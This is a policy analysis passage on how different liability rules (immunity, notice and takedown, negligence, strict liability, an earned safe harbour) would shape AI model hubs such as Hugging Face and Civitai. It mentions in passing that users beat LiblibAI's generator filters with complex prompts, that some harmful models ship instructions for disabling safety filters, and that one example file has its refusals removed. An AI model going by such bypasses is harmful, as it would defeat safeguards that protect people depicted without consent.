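FOSTA, a law enacted in April 2018, added a sex-trafficking exception to Section 230 and made it a crime to run a website with the intent to promote prostitution. GAO's *Sex Trafficking* (2021), a report from Congress's audit office, found that prosecutors had brought only one case under the new criminal provision by March 2021, partly because older laws were working well. One person had sued for damages under FOSTA, and the court dismissed the case.

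Website owners took the threat more seriously. Many sites that advertised commercial sex closed or suspended their US operations, and others moved their servers to countries where prostitution is legal. Getting evidence from a company abroad can take months or years. The FBI also found it harder to locate victims after the authorities seized Backpage, the largest site, because Backpage had usually answered requests for information.

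GAO couldn't separate the law's effects from those of the seizure, which happened five days before the law was enacted. Craigslist's reaction is easier to attribute to the law, because it closed its American personal ads in March 2018, days after the Senate passed the bill and two weeks before the seizure. It said that it couldn't take the risk without endangering its other services. Brookings' *The politics of Section 230 reform* adds that the law probably put sex workers in more danger, because some lost the websites they relied on and had to work on the street.

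A large general hub would probably do what Craigslist did and drop the risky category. Likeness adapters earn Hugging Face little, so if they became a serious legal risk, it could remove them all, including those that people make of themselves. A site that depends on adult image models would have more reason to move abroad, where victims would find it harder to sue.

### Civitai's withdrawal from the United Kingdom

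The UK's Online Safety Act imposes duties that apply before anyone sues. It covers foreign sites that target British users and requires them to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content (DLA Piper, 2025). Fines can reach £18 million or 10% of global revenue, and senior officers may face criminal liability.

Civitai blocked British visitors from 11:59 p.m. UTC on 24 July 2025. In a notice preserved in the forum thread *Civitai, a popular platform for hosting AI-generated images and a model repository*, the company blamed age checks, legal risk assessments and personal liability for staff, and said compliance was not feasible for "a team of our size". This is the company's own account, but it is plausible, since Gorwa and Veale reported that Civitai had fewer than ten known employees in 2023. Civitai had also banned models of real people two months before it left, so keeping those models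 can't have been its reason for leaving.

The Act imposes costs on a site even if no one is harmed, while damages from a lawsuit grow with the harm. Civitai's exit is therefore better evidence of how small hubs would react to compulsory checks than to lawsuits.

Other sites made the same choice. According to Archive Team's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, repo.or.cz, a public code host, began blocking British visitors five days after Civitai did. 404 Media's *Many UK Users Soon Won't Be Able to Access Pornhub* reported that Aylo, the much larger company that owns Pornhub, complied for six months before deciding to restrict British access from February 2026. But one small operator, whose statement Willison (2025) republished, cancelled a planned block. He still thought a hobby site couldn't comply, but decided the risk was low enough to wait for a direct threat from the regulator.

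Ofcom, the British regulator, lets sites block British users instead of adopting safety measures. Its *Online suicide forum investigation and review of enforcement powers* (2026) concludes that a foreign forum's block on British visitors was the most the Online Safety Act could achieve. Pressure from Ofcom has also made some sites safer. Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023* reports that after Ofcom contacted 25 high-risk services in autumn 2026, several adopted a shared system for recognising intimate images and several others blocked British users.

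Visitors can easily get around a block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be in another country. Linklaters' *The first proper year of the UK's Online Safety Act* reports that VPN use jumped in July 2025, but that Ofcom says it later returned to its earlier level. If the woman in file A lives in England, a block might stop a classmate with only a casual interest from downloading the adapter. But it would also make the file harder for her to find and report, and people elsewhere could still use it.

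Partnership on AI notes that developers' licences for advanced open models may restrict use by location. Meta's licence for the Llama 3.2 models that process images grants no rights to people who live in the European Union or companies based there. Tencent has excluded the EU, the UK and South Korea from licences for some of its Hunyuan models. A clause like this is easy to add and helps a developer argue that it never supplied the market, but it can't stop a European from downloading a copy that someone else has repackaged.

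### Full immunity

With full immunity, how much a hub moderated would depend on its concern for its reputation and on pressure from its business partners. Hugging Face would probably keep removing a few notorious models, as it did with GPT-4chan, and leave most decisions about gating and documentation to uploaders. Meta, for example, chose to restrict access to its Llama 2 models, and Hugging Face checked each request against a list of approved email addresses.

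A small hub might do much less. Gorwa and Veale report that Civitai's staff admitted in early 2023 that they had copied their terms from a standard host and that none of them were lawyers. The company later launched Vault, private storage that lets users keep a model after Civitai deletes it from the public site.

If hubs were immune, hobbyists and repackagers would stay anonymous and have no legal reason to leave. Hubs would need insurance mainly for legal costs, and could offer to run almost any model if the immunity also covered the model's output. They might still block users in countries with stricter laws. One advantage is that files would stay on sites that keep records and respond to the police. Investigators lost such a site when Backpage closed.

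### Notice and takedown

The best evidence on takedowns comes from American copyright law. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield surveyed and interviewed nearly three dozen hosts and notice senders for the first study in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016). Most hosts received few notices and had staff read them. Others processed huge numbers automatically, and some went beyond what the law required by adding filters, hash matching or a way for trusted complainants to remove material directly. Volume can grow quickly. Google's search service received fewer than 100 requests in 2009 and 345 million in 2014, according to Copyright Evidence's *Karaganis and Urban (2015)*.

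Urban and colleagues also sampled more than 108 million requests from a public archive and judged nearly 30% to be questionable. In one request out of 25, the material didn't match the work it had supposedly copied. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* objects that most of these requests went to Google. That is a good reason not to apply the 30% figure to hubs, because automated systems that search for pirated films and music send a different kind of request from those hubs would receive.

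A second sample, from Google's image search, may be more like what a hub would receive, since most of the notices came from individuals and small businesses. About 70% of them were questionable, but one person had sent 53% of them. If all of that person's notices were invalid, as the researchers think likely, about 36% of the remaining notices were questionable.

Uploaders rarely contested takedown notices. Hosts described counter-notices as impractical, and the samples contained no sign of their use. Hosts also feared large damages if they ignored a valid notice, so they had reason to remove material when in doubt.

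A large hub would probably start with a complaint form and add hash matching as complaints increased. A small hub would delete a reported file without much investigation. Under the American rules, a hobbyist would have to give a name and address to object, so many would accept the removal or upload the file again under another name. Repackagers would carry on until someone complained about their copies. Major developers might themselves report copies that break their licences.

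A hub would need to do little more than reply promptly to be protected from liability. It would therefore have no strong reason to verify uploaders, test models before listing them or move abroad, and an insurer could cover it fairly cheaply. Hosted inference would need separate rules.

### Negligence

Under a negligence rule, hubs would run the checks they expected a court to consider reasonable. Chinese hubs offer some evidence of what those checks might be, though they also answer to censors. According to GitCode's *Pre-release Status*, the Chinese code and model host reviews submissions and holds back a model if its description has fewer than 200 words, if important files are missing or if its name is only "test". These checks are easy to run, but they concern documentation. An uploader could meet the length requirement with 200 words of filler, and the name "Test model" would seem to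 satisfy the rule on names.

A hub's written rules can also be much stricter than its enforcement. Wang and colleagues compared the policies of seven hubs and found that China's LiblibAI restricts 16 of the 17 kinds of harmful image model in their study, compared with ten for Civitai and eight for Hugging Face. They still found 1,708 such models on LiblibAI, but only 20 on ModelScope, another Chinese hub. The hubs differ in size and speciality, so the counts don't show which hub screens best.

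LiblibAI's controls on its own generator also failed. According to the OECD's *LiblibAI Generates Inappropriate Content Due to Moderation Failure* (2026), users bypassed them with complex prompts to produce sexually explicit videos. The company apologised and tightened its moderation after the state broadcaster CCTV exposed the problem.

A large hub facing negligence claims would probably scan model pages and embedded captions, send suspicious files to moderators and keep records to show a court. It might verify the identity of anyone who uploads an adapter depicting a real person, and require a login to download file B. For hosted inference, it would filter prompts and outputs. A small hub would have to buy these services or host fewer kinds of model, and if the checks cost too much it might block users in the country, as Civitai did.

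Insurers would probably ask which checks a hub runs before setting a price. The hub might also require uploaders to indemnify it, which means promising to cover the hub's losses. A major developer could honour that promise and would already have test results to supply. A hobbyist's promise would be almost worthless, so hobbyists would face more questions and longer waits. The few accounts that produce most compressed language models could register and record their sources, while people who only occasionally repackage models might stop uploading or move to a less demanding site.

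### Liability only for purpose-built tools

A rule limited to purpose-built tools would hardly affect a major developer unless it advertised a general model for abuse. Large hubs would remove models whose pages offered fake nudes or fraud. They might also ban every adapter of a real person, because checking consent costs more than refusing the file. Craigslist's decision and Civitai's ban both suggest they would go that far.

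Most hobbyists and repackagers wouldn't need to verify their identity or insure themselves. People who make abusive tools would rewrite their descriptions or sell elsewhere. Wang and colleagues found that some already use other sites. One developer of a harmful model offered a light version on Civitai and the full version on the subscription site Patreon. Another advertised a training service through a shop on the payment site Ko-fi. The shop had recorded more than 3,000 payments.

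A small hub built around abusive models would have to change its business or leave. A general hub would need to do little testing beyond reading pages and investigating complaints, and it could keep running general models for customers. The rule would give hubs a reason to avoid words like "nudify" in their own menus, although renaming a category wouldn't make its contents safer.

### Strict liability

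Strict liability would change releases the most. Because a hub earns little from most files, it would refuse many whose value to users outweighs the risk. A large hub would probably accept models only from developers that could prove their identity, supply test results and indemnify it, which would exclude most hobbyists and repackagers.

Insurance might not solve the problem, because insurers have no long record of claims against hubs to base prices on, and one popular model can cause thousands of losses at once. A hub could recover some of the cost by charging to run models and monitoring their use, so it might replace free downloads with hosted inference. Researchers would then lose access to many of the weights.

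A major developer could publish weights on its own website, sell access without releasing them, or use a hub in another country. It could also use peer-to-peer sharing, in which downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another. The French developer Mistral released its first model that way in 2023, so a well-known company doesn't need a hub to find an audience. Hobbyists have fewer followers and would depend more on foreign hubs and chat groups, as the people who saved Civitai's adapters did. Repackagers would probably use the same channels as hobbyists, because most of their users want a file that installs easily.

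Under strict liability, small hubs would close, move, or block users in the country that adopted the rule. Blocking is realistic when that country is a small part of a hub's market. Blocking would be much harder for an American company if the United States adopted strict liability, because the company would lose its home market and American courts could still reach its assets.

Peer-to-peer networks work best for popular files, since someone must stay online to share them. These networks would keep files B and C available. File A might disappear from public networks after a few weeks, but her classmates could still send it to one another directly.

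### A safe harbour that hubs have to earn

Lawmakers could instead protect hubs that follow a fixed set of practices and let victims sue other hubs for negligence. Four practices would address weaknesses in the current system, although uploaders, complainants and hubs could try to game each of them.

Hubs could verify the identity of anyone who uploads a sensitive file, such as an adapter trained to depict a real person. Hugging Face already lets uploaders collect contact details from downloaders, but Gorwa and Veale suggest that this may be "friction theatre" because nobody verifies the details. An independent company could check uploaders' documents, keep their names from the public and disclose them under a court order. A regulator would then inspect a sample of uploads. Some people would use someone else's identity or label a face adapter as an art style. The hub should lose its protection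 from liability if the page or captions made the true subject obvious. Otherwise, it would have no reason to question the label.

A lineage rule would require uploaders to name the source of each modified model. Software could compare the model's weights with those of the named source, and outside auditors could repeat the comparison on a random sample. An uploader might hide the source by merging several models, a technique Wang and colleagues found in 211 harmful models. The records would be most useful for ordinary compressed copies of file B, because the people who make them usually have no reason to lie.

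Hash lists would stop exact copies of listed files from moving between hubs. This seems feasible, since Ofcom (2025) reported that file-sharing services had adopted automated detection during its enforcement work on child abuse images. An independent body should run the list, because a single wrong entry could remove a lawful model everywhere. Its staff could test hubs by trying to upload listed files. Uploaders could still evade the list by changing a file slightly. Complainants might also try to add models they merely disliked, so each entry would need evidence and a right of appeal.

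Response deadlines are the easiest practice to check, because a hub's system records when a complaint arrives and when staff act. But a hub could meet every deadline by deleting whatever people reported, so the regulator would also have to examine wrongful removals. Urban and colleagues recommend requiring complainants to swear that their claims are accurate, raising the penalties for false notices and storing notices in a central archive. These measures would also suit model hubs if the archive hid victims' names.

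Requiring every image model to include a safety filter would achieve less. Wang and colleagues classed 1,141 full models as harmful. Only 45 of them included the most common filter, and eight of those came with instructions for turning it off.

### Storage and hosted inference

Lawmakers could keep notice-based protection for storage and require reasonable care when a hub runs a model. This would match the hub's duties to what it can control. In December 2023, 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* reported that Civitai had applied a new filter, Safe Helper (Minor), to more than 1.4 million images. LiblibAI's failure shows that filters need regular testing, which a regulator could do by sending its own prompts.

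A hub might try to avoid the stricter duty by moving its generator to a separate company. The duty should therefore fall on whoever runs the model, and also on the hub if it sends users to that company with one click and shares the income. Another danger is that hubs would stop running risky models and offer only downloads, though most would probably prefer to add controls because hosted inference earns money.

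### Size thresholds

Small hubs have a good case for lighter duties. Urban and colleagues warn that making every host adopt the largest companies' systems would keep new competitors out. But staff size is a poor measure of a hub's potential for harm. In 2023 Civitai's tiny staff ran a site with an estimated 25 to 30 million visits a month. An exemption based on staff size could have applied to Civitai, the main source of likeness adapters.

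A threshold based on downloads would work better, with no exemption for hubs that specialise in sexual likenesses. A regulator could check the hub's own figures against outside traffic estimates. Owners might split one site into several, so the count should include every site under common control. It should also include archives that link to files elsewhere, or a hub could avoid the threshold by moving its storage to another company.

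### What would happen to files A to D

The table gives the likely outcomes if each rule applied to all four files, ignoring the exceptions in current law. These outcomes are inferences, and those under strict liability are the least certain because no hub has faced it. File D is also hard to predict under negligence, since a court might expect the developer, but not the hub, to test for memorised material.

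| Regime | File A: private woman's likeness | File B: refusals removed | File C: general model | File D: memorised works or images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full immunity | Stays unless the hub objects | Stays | Stays | Stays unless the hub objects |
| Notice and takedown | Goes after she complains; renamed copies remain | Stays | Stays | Whole model goes after a valid notice |
| Negligence | Hub refuses it if its purpose is apparent | Stays, perhaps behind a login | Stays, with test results | Goes after credible evidence |
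| Purpose-built tools only | Hub bans it; disguised copies return | Stays unless its page advertises crime | Stays | Stays, as nobody built it for copying or abuse |
| Strict liability | Hub refuses it; private sharing continues | Moves to foreign hubs and peer-to-peer networks | Stays only if the developer covers the risk | Hub refuses it if testing reveals the problem |
| Earned safe harbour | Hub refuses it without her consent | Stays, with its source recorded | Stays | Goes by a deadline; other hubs block exact copies |
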